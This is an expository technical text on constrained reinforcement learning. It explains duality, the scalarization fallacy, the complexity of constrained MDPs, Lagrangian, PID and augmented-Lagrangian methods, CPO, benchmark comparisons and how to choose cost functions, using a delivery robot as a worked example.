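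A designer could easily run into this without noticing. Suppose the agent starts on the left half the time in training and learns to move right whenever it can, giving an expected cost of 0. If the same policy is deployed where 80 per cent of starts are on the left, its expected cost is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, which violates the constraint. Whether a policy is feasible therefore depends on the mix of starting states as well as on the cost function and threshold, though there are bounds on how much the expected cost can change when the mix changes.

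The example also shows that averaging over starting states can allow a rule the designer might reject. An agent that starts on the left and moves has a positive cost every time. This is acceptable only because runs that start on the right have costs below the limit. If the designer wanted the limit to hold from each starting state separately, the agent could never leave the left.

### Why the right weight does not recover the right policy

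Setting a fixed penalty equal to the multiplier of 50 does not work, although it seems as if it should. Duality, a part of optimisation theory, explains both why this choice is tempting and why it fails.

For any non-negative weights $\lambda_k$, the Lagrangian of a CMDP is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\bigl(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\bigr).$$

The Lagrangian $L$ subtracts a fixed penalty for each cost from a policy's reward, then adds back the total penalty for a policy exactly at the threshold. For a feasible policy, the amount added back is at least as large as the penalty subtracted, so the largest value of $L$ over all policies is an upper bound on the best constrained reward. With a threshold of 0.05, the delivery robot's largest Lagrangian value is 8 at a weight of 40, 7.5 at a weight of 50 and 7.8 at a weight of 60. The lowest of these bounds, 7.5, equals the reward of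 the best constrained policy, which means the problem has zero duality gap. If the robot were not allowed to randomise, its constrained optimum would drop to 7 while the lowest bound stayed at 7.5, and the gap would be 0.5.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, show that the duality gap is zero in a setting closer to robotics, where an agent must stay inside a safe region with high probability and does not know the transition probabilities. They replace the probability of never leaving the region with the sum over time of the probability of being inside it, which makes the requirement an ordinary CMDP constraint. For policies with a limited number of parameters, such as neural networks, the gap may not be zero, but it becomes arbitrarily small as the class of policies becomes richer.

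The result holds even though the problem is not convex in the policy, because the problem is a linear program in the shares of time, and a linear program has no duality gap. In the two-state world with $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, the policy whose costs and rewards lie halfway between those of always staying on the left and those of moving right at once stays with probability 2/3, not 1/2. Its shares of time, however, are the plain average of theirs.

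Paternain and colleagues conclude that penalty weights and constraint specifications trace the same Pareto front, the set of combinations of reward and safety in which neither can improve without the other getting worse. For the delivery robot, the front is the straight line from 0.02 incidents and a reward of 6 to 0.10 incidents and a reward of 10. A reader might infer that a designer who knew the correct multiplier could put it in the reward, run any ordinary algorithm and obtain the constrained solution.

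Szepesvári calls this the scalarization fallacy. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy among its best ones, so an algorithm that solves the penalised problem may correctly return a deterministic policy. But in some constrained problems, every deterministic policy is worse than the best randomised one. The algorithm can then solve the penalised problem correctly, with the right weight, and still return the wrong policy for the constrained problem. The constrained solution is one of the best policies for the penalised reward, but many other policies score equally well on that reward, and most of them are infeasible or earn too little.

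At a penalty weight of 50, every mixture of the delivery robot's fast and slow routes has the same penalised reward, though their incident rates range from 0.02 to 0.10. Maximising the penalised reward therefore doesn't single out the mixture with an incident rate of 0.05. At any other weight, the optimal policy is to always use one of the two routes.

Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each of the three moves with equal probability, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does, so "always rock" is as good a reply as any. But if she plays rock every time, Bob can gain by switching to paper. He has nothing to gain from changing only if Alice also picks each move with equal probability. Similarly, only the policy that takes the fast route on 37.5 per cent of trips gives no reason to move the weight away from 50. A robot that always takes the fast route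 has too many incidents, so the weight should go up. One that always takes the slow route has fewer incidents than the limit, so the weight should go down. Algorithms that keep adjusting the weight use this information, although they can oscillate between the two routes.

The shape of the Pareto front determines how often a fixed weight fails. At a corner of the front, a range of weights selects the same point. For example, any weight above 50 gives the slow route, which is the solution for a threshold of 0.02, and any weight between 40 and about 67 gives the middle route in the version where its reward is 8. This agrees with the earlier finding that fixed penalties do best with requirements at the strict end. Where the front is curved, each point has its own weight. Suppose a robot chooses a speed $v$ and has a reward of $v$ and $v^2/100$ incidents per trip. A threshold of 0.04 and a fixed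 weight of 25 then both give a speed of 2, with no ties and no need for randomness.

With finitely many states and actions, though, the front for a single constraint is always a chain of straight segments, and the tie occurs at every threshold except those at the joints. How much this matters for fixed weights depends on the length of the segments. A large problem can have many joints, and if the segments between them are short, the nearest deterministic policy misses the threshold by so little that the designer may not care. The delivery robot is close to the worst case because a single segment covers the entire range.

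### Two readings of the reward hypothesis

These results bear on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical reward. Szepesvári notes that this can be read either as advice to researchers to concentrate on problems with a single objective or as the claim that one reward function is enough for whatever problem an agent is supposed to solve.

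The second claim fails for the delivery robot whatever rewards we assign to the three routes, not only when we subtract a multiple of the cost. The expected reward of a mixture is a weighted average of the rewards of its parts, so it can never exceed both of them, and no reward function makes the 37.5 per cent mixture the only best policy. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis appears to be limiting unless the original problem had no constraints on expected returns or costs.

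Paternain and colleagues' result supports a more favourable reading of the hypothesis. If weights and thresholds trace the same front, any trade-off the designer can get with constraints is also available with a weighted reward, and constraints only give the designer a better way to specify the one they want. Paternain and colleagues recommend constraints for this practical reason, saying that the relationship between weights and specifications is not trivial and that the constrained problem is often much simpler to specify.

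A defender of the hypothesis could also question the goal. Somebody who strictly prefers a mixture of two routes to either route alone is not maximising the expected value of anything, because the expected value of a mixture cannot exceed that of the better route. On this view, a limit of 0.05 incidents is rarely what the robot's owner ultimately wants. It stands in for something else, such as the terms of an insurance policy, and an owner who wrote down the real losses would not need to randomise. This argument is persuasive where the losses can be written down, but where a regulator or a contract imposes an average rate, the rate itself is the requirement, whatever theory of preference the owner holds.

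Szepesvári claims only that no MDP *with the same states and actions* can replace a CMDP, which leaves open whether an MDP with different states could. Roijers and colleagues, in a survey he discusses, likewise take the hypothesis to require converting several objectives into one without changing the available policies, and they find that this will hardly ever work. Szepesvári considers that a rather specific interpretation. Suppose the delivery robot can see a random number between 0 and 1 before each trip, and its penalty per incident is 40 when the number is below 0.375 and 60 otherwise. The fast, middle and slow routes are then worth 6, 5 and 5.2 when the penalty is 40, and 4, 4 and 4.8 when it is 60. An ordinary algorithm maximising this single reward takes the fast route on exactly 37.5 per cent of trips, and no other policy does as well.

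So a single reward can represent the constrained solution if the designer enlarges the problem. But to write that reward, the designer had to know 0.375 and the critical weight of 50, which required solving the constrained problem first. The hypothesis still holds as a claim about what rewards can represent, but it is less helpful to someone who hasn't yet written a reward, since they could state a limit of 0.05 without knowing either number.

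Szepesvári himself is divided. He thinks methods developed for a single reward remain valuable, because an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps can be reused under constraints as long as another process keeps correcting the weights. He sees this as a reason to study the simpler problem thoroughly before the harder one.

### How hard the problem is to compute

A CMDP with known transition probabilities and a common discount factor can be written as a linear program. Linear programs have had polynomial-time algorithms since 1979, so solving such a CMDP is computationally easy in principle. Checking whether a single constraint can be met is easier still, because the designer only has to solve an ordinary MDP that minimises the cost and compare the minimum cost with the threshold.

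The problem becomes much harder if the designer refuses to let the agent randomise. Szepesvári, drawing on work by Eugene Feinberg, proves that it is then NP-hard even to tell whether a feasible policy exists. The proof turns a famous routing puzzle into a CMDP. Given $N$ towns joined by one-way roads, is there a round trip that visits every town exactly once? Let the towns be states and the roads actions, and give the agent a reward of 1 each time it leaves its home town. An agent that returns home every $m$ steps has a return of

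$$1 + \gamma^m + \gamma^{2m} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^m}.$$

Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, force the return to equal $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, so the agent must come home after exactly $N$ steps. A deterministic agent always leaves a given town by the same road. If it visited a town twice before reaching home, it would loop forever and never get home, so the $N$ steps must take it through $N$ different towns. A feasible deterministic policy therefore exists if and only if there is a round trip through $N$ different towns.

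An agent that can randomise can easily satisfy the constraints without solving the puzzle. With four towns and $\gamma = 0.5$, the required return is 16/15. Suppose there is no round trip through all four towns, but one road from home leads to a town with a road straight back, and another leads to a pair of towns from which there is no way home. An agent that takes the first road with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4 still has a return of exactly 16/15.

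A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in NP, including many scheduling, routing and logic puzzles. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but the search may still take less than fully exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that in October 2026 OpenAI proved that satisfiability problems of fixed clause size, which include the standard example of an NP-complete problem, can be solved somewhat faster than fully exponential time. The new method is still far from polynomial, so a designer who insists on deterministic behaviour should still expect large instances to be difficult in the worst case.

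Using different discount factors for different costs causes similar difficulties. A designer might want to count a delivery robot's collisions far into the future but its noise only over the next few minutes. A policy has a separate occupancy measure for each discount factor, so one set of shares no longer determines all the sums, and the linear program above no longer applies. Feinberg proved in 2000 that checking feasibility is NP-hard for problems with $m$ states and $2m-1$ constraints that all have distinct discount factors. This is a worst-case result with nearly twice as many constraints as states, so it does not show that two or three discount factors make a problem intractable.

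With a common discount factor, one theoretical question remained open for longer. Szepesvári asked in 2020 whether finite CMDPs with a fixed discount factor have a *strongly* polynomial algorithm. The classic algorithms for linear programming are only weakly polynomial. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that both the number of arithmetic operations and the effort each one takes may grow with the number of bits needed to write down the data. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of states, actions and constraints, so writing a threshold as 0.0500001 instead of 0.05 must not increase the bound on the number of operations.

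Ordinary discounted MDPs already had such an algorithm. In *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026) list these MDPs among the linear programs that are tractable because the nonzero variables at each corner stay within suitable bounds. Adding a cost constraint can destroy that property. At a threshold of 0.020001, the delivery robot takes the fast route on only 0.00125 per cent of trips, and the designer can make this share arbitrarily small by moving the threshold closer to 0.02. In October 2026, Dadush and colleagues wrote that whether all linear programs have such an algorithm was still "an outstanding open question".

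OpenAI answered it on 24 November 2026 with a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts describes this as one of the two big open problems in optimisation, and *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also covers the result. The algorithm also settles Szepesvári's question, because a finite CMDP with a common discount factor is a linear program with one variable per state-action pair, one constraint per state and one per cost. Computing each coefficient takes only a few multiplications and subtractions, so the whole procedure is strongly polynomial. The result is slightly better than he asked for, since the algorithm treats $\gamma$ as part of the input and the discount factor need not be fixed in advance.

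The new algorithm does not make the two NP-hard problems easier, since neither is a linear program of manageable size. It also helps little with the robots and game characters of reinforcement learning. A machine with ten sensors, each with 100 possible readings, already has $10^{20}$ states, and the linear program needs at least one variable per state. It also needs the transition probabilities, which an agent learning by trial and error does not have.

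## How Lagrangian methods set the weights during training

When solving the linear program is impractical, Lagrangian methods search for the multiplier and the policy together. The only extra information they require is an estimate of the current policy's cost.

### The multiplier update

With one constraint and a given multiplier $\lambda$, the agent faces the same problem as with a fixed penalty. Training repeats three steps:

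1. Improve the policy on the reward $R - \lambda C$.
2. Run the policy for some episodes and estimate its expected cost $\hat J_C$.
3. Replace the multiplier $\lambda$ by $\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\bigr)$.

Here $\eta$ is the step size, which the designer chooses. Without the floor at zero, a long period of low costs could make the multiplier negative, and the agent would then earn reward for incurring costs. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case $\eta = 0$, in which the multiplier stays at its initial value.

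Suppose the delivery robot's threshold is 0.04 incidents per trip, the step size is 400, and step 1 always finds the best policy for the current multiplier. The fast route is best when the multiplier is below 50, and the slow route is best above that.

| Round | Multiplier | Best route | Incidents per trip | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 0.10 | +24 |
| 2 | 24 | Fast | 0.10 | +24 |
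| 3 | 48 | Fast | 0.10 | +24 |
| 4 | 72 | Slow | 0.02 | −8 |
| 5 | 64 | Slow | 0.02 | −8 |
| 6 | 56 | Slow | 0.02 | −8 |
| 7 | 48 | Fast | 0.10 | +24 |

Round 7 is the same as round 3, so the robot repeats this cycle of four rounds forever. One round in four uses the fast route, which gives an average of $(0.10 + 3 \times 0.02)/4 = 0.04$ incidents and a reward of 7 per trip. The best constrained policy, which takes the fast route on a quarter of trips, has the same averages. But the robot never learns that policy, because in every round it takes either only the fast route or only the slow route.

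With a smaller step size of 40, the policy still jumps between the two extremes, although the multiplier ends up cycling between 49.6 and 52, much closer to the correct value of 50. The robot also takes the fast route for the first 21 rounds instead of the first three, because the multiplier takes longer to grow. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting, and that physical systems often need separate safeguards during training.

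### Which policy to deploy

The average over the cycle meets the threshold because each round adds at least $\eta$ times that round's excess cost to the multiplier, which stays bounded. If the multiplier starts at zero, the average excess after $N$ rounds is at most $\lambda_N/(\eta N)$. The robot's multiplier never goes above 72, so its average excess is at most $72/(400N)$, or 0.0018 incidents per trip after 100 rounds. As long as the multiplier stays bounded, the average violation shrinks towards zero, even if the policy never settles.

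This is an average over the history of training, but a designer has to deploy a particular policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, explain that the theoretical guarantees typically apply to a mixture policy. To use one, the designer stores every policy from training and picks among them at random. That takes a lot of memory when each policy is a neural network, and any single policy may break the limit badly. The frequency of drawing also matters. If the delivery robot draws a policy before each trip, it follows the best constrained policy. If a company draws only once for each robot, a quarter of its robots will always take the fast route, with two and a half times the permitted rate of incidents, although the fleet average is still 0.04.

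According to Lu and colleagues, people in practice usually deploy the last policy and give up the guarantee. For the delivery robot, the outcome then depends on when training stops. Three of the four stopping points in the cycle give the slow route, which is safe but earns 6 instead of 7, and the fourth gives the fast route. A designer therefore can't assume that the last policy meets the threshold, and needs to measure its cost separately.

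### Whether the policy or the multiplier should move faster

In the table, the policy adapts completely before the multiplier changes. Similarly, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that proofs of convergence have relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so the agent may violate the constraint for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

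Szepesvári's more basic objection is that this order cannot work when the solution needs randomness. A policy that adapts quickly reaches the best response to the current multiplier, which is generally deterministic. He proposes updating the multiplier quickly and the policy slowly instead. With that order, if the delivery robot began to take the fast route on more than a quarter of its trips, the multiplier would rise well above 50 before the share had changed much, and would push the share back down.

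Szepesvári simulated a problem with one state and two actions, in which the agent should take the first action as rarely as possible but at least half the time. He updated the policy and the multiplier at different speeds, with step sizes proportional to $1/k$ for the slower one and $1/\sqrt{k}$ for the faster one, where $k$ counts the updates. When the policy was slower, it converged to the correct probability of one half. When the multiplier was slower, the multiplier converged but the probability kept swinging between its extremes. He says that nearly all the papers on learning in CMDPs that use two speeds make the multiplier the slower one.

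The simulation confirms the objection for problems like the delivery robot's, but it supports the proposed cure less strongly. Szepesvári motivates the cure with a theorem, but he says the Lagrangian of a CMDP does not satisfy the theorem's conditions, and he had not seen a complete analysis. Even his successful run oscillated and converged slowly enough to worry him. Stooke and colleagues also found a practical drawback. On a simulated task with a four-legged robot, raising the multiplier's learning rate shrank the oscillations until they disappeared, but it also reduced the return. The cost estimates were noisy, and a fast multiplier swung between extremes in response.

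The objection also depends on the best reply being deterministic, which an entropy bonus changes. Suppose the delivery robot receives a bonus equal to the entropy of its choice of route. Each multiplier then has a single best policy, which randomises and changes smoothly with the multiplier. With the same step size of 400, the multiplier settles at about 66. The final policy takes the fast route on about 17 per cent of trips and the middle route on 23 per cent, with an average of 0.04 incidents and an average reward of about 6.9. Stability reduces the reward by 0.1 units and involves some use of a route that the best policy would avoid. Lu and colleagues list several earlier methods that use terms of this kind to make the last policy converge, though they consider these methods hard to implement or limited to simplified settings.

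### PID control

Deep reinforcement learning usually changes the policy gradually, with a limited number of gradient steps between multiplier updates. Oscillations still occur, but for a different reason. If the delivery robot slowly adjusts its share of fast trips, the share falls whenever the multiplier is above 50, and the multiplier rises whenever the share is above 25 per cent. By the time the share has fallen to 25 per cent, the multiplier is at its peak, so the share keeps falling and the robot becomes far too cautious. Likewise, when the share rises back to 25 per cent, the multiplier is at its lowest, so the share keeps rising.

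Stooke and colleagues recognised this pattern from control engineering. The usual update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller produces exactly this delay of a quarter of a cycle. They replaced it with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, one of the most widely used tools in that field. If $\Delta = J_C - d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running sum of past excesses with a floor at zero, and $J_C^{\text{prev}}$ is the cost in the previous round, the multiplier is

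$$\lambda = \max\Bigl(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\max(0,\, J_C - J_C^{\text{prev}})\Bigr).$$

The proportional term depends only on the current cost. With $K_P = 400$, it adds 24 to the delivery robot's multiplier at 0.10 incidents per trip, 8 at 0.06 and nothing at 0.04, so it shrinks as the incident rate falls toward the threshold. The derivative term responds to rising costs even below the threshold, so it can prevent a violation. The integral term is still needed because it is the only one that keeps growing when a small violation persists.

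In a task where the four-legged robot had to press buttons without touching hazards, the plain method oscillated at all four limits tested, and a proportional term damped the oscillations. Stooke and colleagues then added up the violations during training in four environments, for many values of $K_I$. The proportional term reduced the total over a wide range of values, so the designer could choose $K_I$ less carefully. However, *Saute RL* (2022) compared PID with a plain Lagrangian method on its own tasks and found no significant difference, even after a good deal of tuning. Both papers were promoting their own methods.

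### Augmented Lagrangians

PID control cannot rescue the robot in the table, which finds the best policy exactly in each round and so jumps between the two routes whatever rule sets the multiplier. An older technique from optimisation, the augmented Lagrangian, changes what the policy maximises:

$$L_c(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \frac{1}{2c}\Bigl(\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + c\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\bigr)^2 - \lambda^2\Bigr).$$

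As long as the expression inside the maximum is positive, this is the ordinary Lagrangian minus $\tfrac{c}{2}(J_C(\pi)-d)^2$. The squared term breaks the tie that a fixed weight leaves between policies. At a multiplier of 50 and a threshold of 0.04, every mixture of the fast and slow routes has an ordinary Lagrangian of 7. The squared term lowers this value for every mixture except the one with exactly 0.04 incidents, so only that mixture is optimal.

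With $c = 400$ and a multiplier step of the same size, the robot again takes the fast route on every trip while the multiplier is 0 and then 24. When the multiplier reaches 48, the robot still takes the fast route on every trip under the plain method, and the multiplier overshoots to 72. Under the augmented method, the robot takes the fast route on only 31.25 per cent of trips, which gives 0.045 incidents and raises the multiplier by just 2, to 50. In the next round the robot takes the fast route on 25 per cent of trips, the multiplier stops changing, and the designer can deploy this policy.

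No ordinary reward could have the same effect, because the squared term depends on the policy's overall expected cost. The penalty for an incident at one step therefore depends on how often incidents happen at other steps, and an algorithm for ordinary MDPs has to recompute its reward as the policy changes. Lu and colleagues show how to do this with standard methods, and prove that the final policy converges for small problems and for a simple class of policies with fewer parameters. The guaranteed convergence is slow. The bound on the number of gradient evaluations grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in reward and cost, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64. On larger robot simulations, which the proofs do not cover, their method performed about as well as established ones.

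Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, found that the two remedies are closely related. For equality constraints, they proved that PI control (PID control without the derivative term) and gradient steps on the augmented Lagrangian produce the same sequence of model parameters, given matching settings and starting values. For inequality constraints, like the limits in a CMDP, the sequences can differ, but under standard conditions both methods converge to the same solutions.

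The equivalence explains why PI control works. A larger proportional coefficient damps oscillations more and makes more solutions reachable, but too large a coefficient can slow convergence. The right value depends on properties of the solution that are unknown in advance, so the designer still has to tune it. The equivalence also requires a single gradient step between multiplier updates. With several steps, PI control optimises the ordinary Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly in that case. Reinforcement learning algorithms often take several steps on each batch of data, so the theorem does not cover them directly.

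Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, start from the observation that a fixed coefficient $c$ corrects every violation of the same size equally strongly. In some regions a tiny change in the policy's parameters alters the cost a great deal, and a strong correction overshoots. In others the cost hardly responds, and the same correction is too weak. Constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO) divides the correction by the squared length of the cost gradient. While a constraint is violated, the policy trains with a weight of

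$$\lambda + \frac{\alpha\,(J_C - d)}{\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert^2},$$

and otherwise with $\lambda$ alone. The designer sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 to control how aggressively the agent returns to the permitted range. At $\alpha = 0$ the method reduces to the plain Lagrangian one. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that the best $\alpha$ depends on the task and that noisy gradient estimates make the scaling less effective.

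### Letting the multiplier change after training

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) accept that the policy may never settle. During training, the agent receives the multiplier as an input alongside the state and learns a good policy for every value the multiplier might take. After deployment, the policy no longer learns, but the agent continues to measure its costs and update the multiplier.

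A monitoring task shows why this is needed. An agent moves between a base and two regions, must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and should otherwise stay at the base. The agent can solve the task by choosing among the available moves with equal probability, but no fixed weighting of the three requirements makes it learn to do so. With a running multiplier, the agent neglects one region until that region's weight has grown enough, then goes there.

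Their theorem covers the actual sequence of actions, not only its expected value. If some policy strictly satisfies the constraints, and the costs are bounded and measured without bias, the long-run average cost meets the threshold with probability one. The long-run reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ is the largest difference between a single step's cost and the threshold.

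For the delivery robot, $B$ is 0.96, because a trip with an incident has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.04. If the robot updates the multiplier after every trip with a step of 400, an incident adds 384 and a trip without one subtracts 16. Starting from zero, the robot takes the fast route until its first incident and then the slow route for at least 21 trips. The guarantee on reward is useless at this step size, because it allows a shortfall of $\eta B^2/2$, which is about 184. With a step of 0.4, the reward is guaranteed to come within 0.2 of the optimum in the long run. However, a multiplier that starts at zero then needs about 2,000 trips to reach 50, and the robot takes the fast route on all of them.

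This approach has an advantage for designers who dislike randomness, because they can trace each choice of route to the robot's recent record. However, the robot must be able to detect incidents after deployment, when there may be nobody labelling them, and it takes more risk after a period without incidents.

### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, does not carry a multiplier over from one update to the next. At every update it looks for a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the policy's parameters that solves a local version of the constrained problem. In the simplified form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives, this is

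$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\; g^{\top}\Delta\theta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C + b^{\top}\Delta\theta \le d, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta \le \delta.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the estimated gradients of reward and cost. The first condition requires the predicted cost after the update to be within the threshold. The second limits how far the update may change the policy's action probabilities, because the predictions are reliable only near the current policy. CPO then tries the proposed step and shortens it if the estimated reward or cost does not change as predicted.

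If the delivery robot had only the fast and slow routes and started with the slow one, CPO would raise the share of fast trips a little at each update and stop at 25 per cent. The share would not cycle, because the robot's incident rate is a linear function of it and CPO would always predict that rate correctly.

For neural networks the predictions are only approximate. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how badly an update can violate a constraint. But the update with the full guarantee takes very small steps when the discount factor is close to 1, so the practical algorithm uses the limit $\delta$ instead. As a result, an error in the predictions can recur at every update and leave the cost above the threshold. A Lagrangian multiplier would keep rising until the measured cost fell to the threshold.

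### How the methods compare in experiments

Ray and colleagues ran the first large comparison in 2019, on the 18 Safety Gym environments with constraints. They allowed an expected cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode and scored each method relative to PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm) trained without constraints. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the multiplier update to PPO, scored 0.24 for return and 0.026 for violation. CPO scored 0.784 for return and 0.593 for violation, so it exceeded the cost limit by more than half as much as an agent that ignored costs. They attributed this to approximation errors in CPO.

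The Lagrangian method kept costs near the limit but lost three quarters of the return. With the four-legged robot its return was 0.0, although the robot learned to walk well without constraints. Ray and colleagues used three random seeds per environment, tuned the settings by hand, and left out a failure predictor that was part of the original CPO. Achiam recounts in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), that Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and led him and his colleagues to PID methods instead.

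The ranking of CPO and PPO-Lagrangian varies between studies. In 2019, CPO earned more reward but broke the cost limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that, under hard constraints, CPO was safe more often than PPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks tested but earned less reward on six. CPO's probability of being safe ranged from 0.77 to 1.0, and PPO-Lagrangian's from 0.45 to 0.86.

Belouadah and colleagues provide a more recent comparison at the original limit of 25, with 12 methods on nine tasks and five seeds each. The table shows the return for four of the methods on six of the tasks, with the cost in brackets:

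| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 22.6 (26.9) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 26.7 (27.4) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| PointButton | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 7.0 (25.0) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| CarButton | 0.5 (25.8) | −1.4 (32.7) | 0.9 (33.3) | 0.7 (23.4) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,639 (28.1) | 1,692 (7.1) |
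| Ant | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,232 (24.5) |

A robot navigates around hazards in the first four tasks and runs under a speed limit in the last two. CPO still exceeds the cost limit on several tasks, though by much less than in 2019. PID control does well on the running tasks, but on the navigation tasks it gets only a fraction of the reward that the plain Lagrangian method gets. This is hard to reconcile with the improvements Stooke and colleagues reported on similar navigation tasks, unless the controller settings or other implementation details explain the difference.

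CSPO stays within the limit on all nine tasks and has the highest return on the navigation tasks among the methods that do. However, Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO and chose a different $\alpha$ for navigation than for running. Its lead over an older augmented Lagrangian method without the scaling is also small on some tasks. On PointGoal, the older method earned 23.1 at a cost of 24.3, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Much of CSPO's improvement over the plain multiplier update on that task may therefore come from penalising violations directly, which the older method already did.

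## Choosing the cost function

All of these methods push a measured cost towards a threshold, but none of them includes a check that the cost measures the right thing. A robot that met the limit of 25 in the Safety Gym comparisons had limited only what the benchmark's designers chose to count as a cost. A new task needs its own cost function, and the definition of a CMDP gives little guidance on writing one, because it allows any rule that assigns numbers to states and actions.

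Ray and colleagues consider this freedom a strength. They describe the range of behaviour that costs can limit as "quite vast", and note that this follows from the reward hypothesis, since costs can express any prohibition if rewards can express any goal. But this also means that a cost function can go wrong in as many ways as a reward function.

An arbitrary cost also makes the threshold hard to interpret. Suppose the delivery robot's designer sets the cost at each step to the square of the robot's speed divided by its distance from the nearest pedestrian. This is reasonable, since driving fast is worse when people are close, but hardly anyone could say whether the discounted sum should stay below 3 or below 300. Roy and colleagues cite experiments on simulated robots in which Zhang and colleagues had to train an agent without constraints, to see what costs it typically incurred, before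 they could pick thresholds. A threshold chosen this way requires the agent to be safer than an unconstrained one, which may not be safe enough.

### Four kinds of cost

Most costs that designers write are of four kinds, which differ in what they make easy to state:

| Kind of cost | Example for the delivery robot | Meaning of the threshold | What the total hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1 for each step in contact with a person | A share of steps | How hard the contact was |
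| Graded | Force of contact in newtons | An average force | Whether there was one blow or many light touches |
| Severity-weighted | 1 for a scrape, 100 for an injury | A number of scrapes or their equivalent | Which harms occurred |
| Resource | Watt-hours drawn from the battery | An energy budget | When the robot used the energy |

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking robots with both indicator and graded costs. They used an indicator for conditions that should hold at every step, such as keeping each joint within its range, and a physical quantity as the cost when some amount of it is unavoidable. A foot on slippery ground always slides a little, so the robot would constantly break a rule against any sliding, but an engineer can sensibly limit the average sliding speed to 0.2 metres per second. An engineer who wants the robot to lift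 its feet at least 10 centimetres can also write that number down directly, with a minus sign because constraints are upper limits.

A graded cost can still miss what the designer cares about. Kim and colleagues' cost for lifting the feet averages over the legs. On its own, it would allow a four-legged robot to lift three feet by 14 centimetres and drag the fourth, since the average is 10.5 centimetres. Their cost for lifting the feet too high uses the highest foot instead, so three low feet can't make up for one that is far too high. Changing the threshold can't make either cost equivalent to the other.

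Costs based on distance have a similar weakness. Suppose the delivery robot's cost at each step is zero when the nearest pedestrian is more than a metre away, and otherwise 1 minus the distance in metres. Ten passes at half a metre, each lasting one step, then cost 5, while four collisions of the same length cost 4. A limit of 4.5 allows the collisions but not the passes. An indicator cost for contact would correctly rank the collisions as worse, but it would also assign zero cost to a pass at one centimetre.

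Resource costs are the easiest to state, because watt-hours and minutes can be added up and the battery or timetable often determines the limit. A discounted sum, however, is no longer an amount of energy, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ a watt-hour used at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of one used at the start. A designer should also ask whether the total matters. Roy and colleagues limited how often their game character's energy fell below a minimum, rather than how much it used, because the character could recharge. Kim and colleagues kept motor effort in the reward, where less is always better, instead of limiting it.

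### The case for indicators

Roy and colleagues avoid most of these choices by allowing only indicator costs. The expected discounted sum is hard to interpret for most costs, but for an indicator cost it is a rate multiplied by a known number.

The derivation is short. Let $I_k(s,a)$ be the indicator of behaviour $k$. Its expected value is the probability that the behaviour occurs. For an episode with steps $t = 0, \dots, T$, the expected discounted sum is therefore

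$$J_{C_k}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t I_k(s_t,a_t)\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{behaviour } k \text{ at step } t).$$

Let $Z = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t$ be the sum of the discount weights. Dividing each weight by $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1, so

$$J_{C_k}(\pi) = Z\,\rho_k(\pi), \qquad \rho_k(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\frac{\gamma^t}{Z}\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{behaviour } k \text{ at step } t).$$

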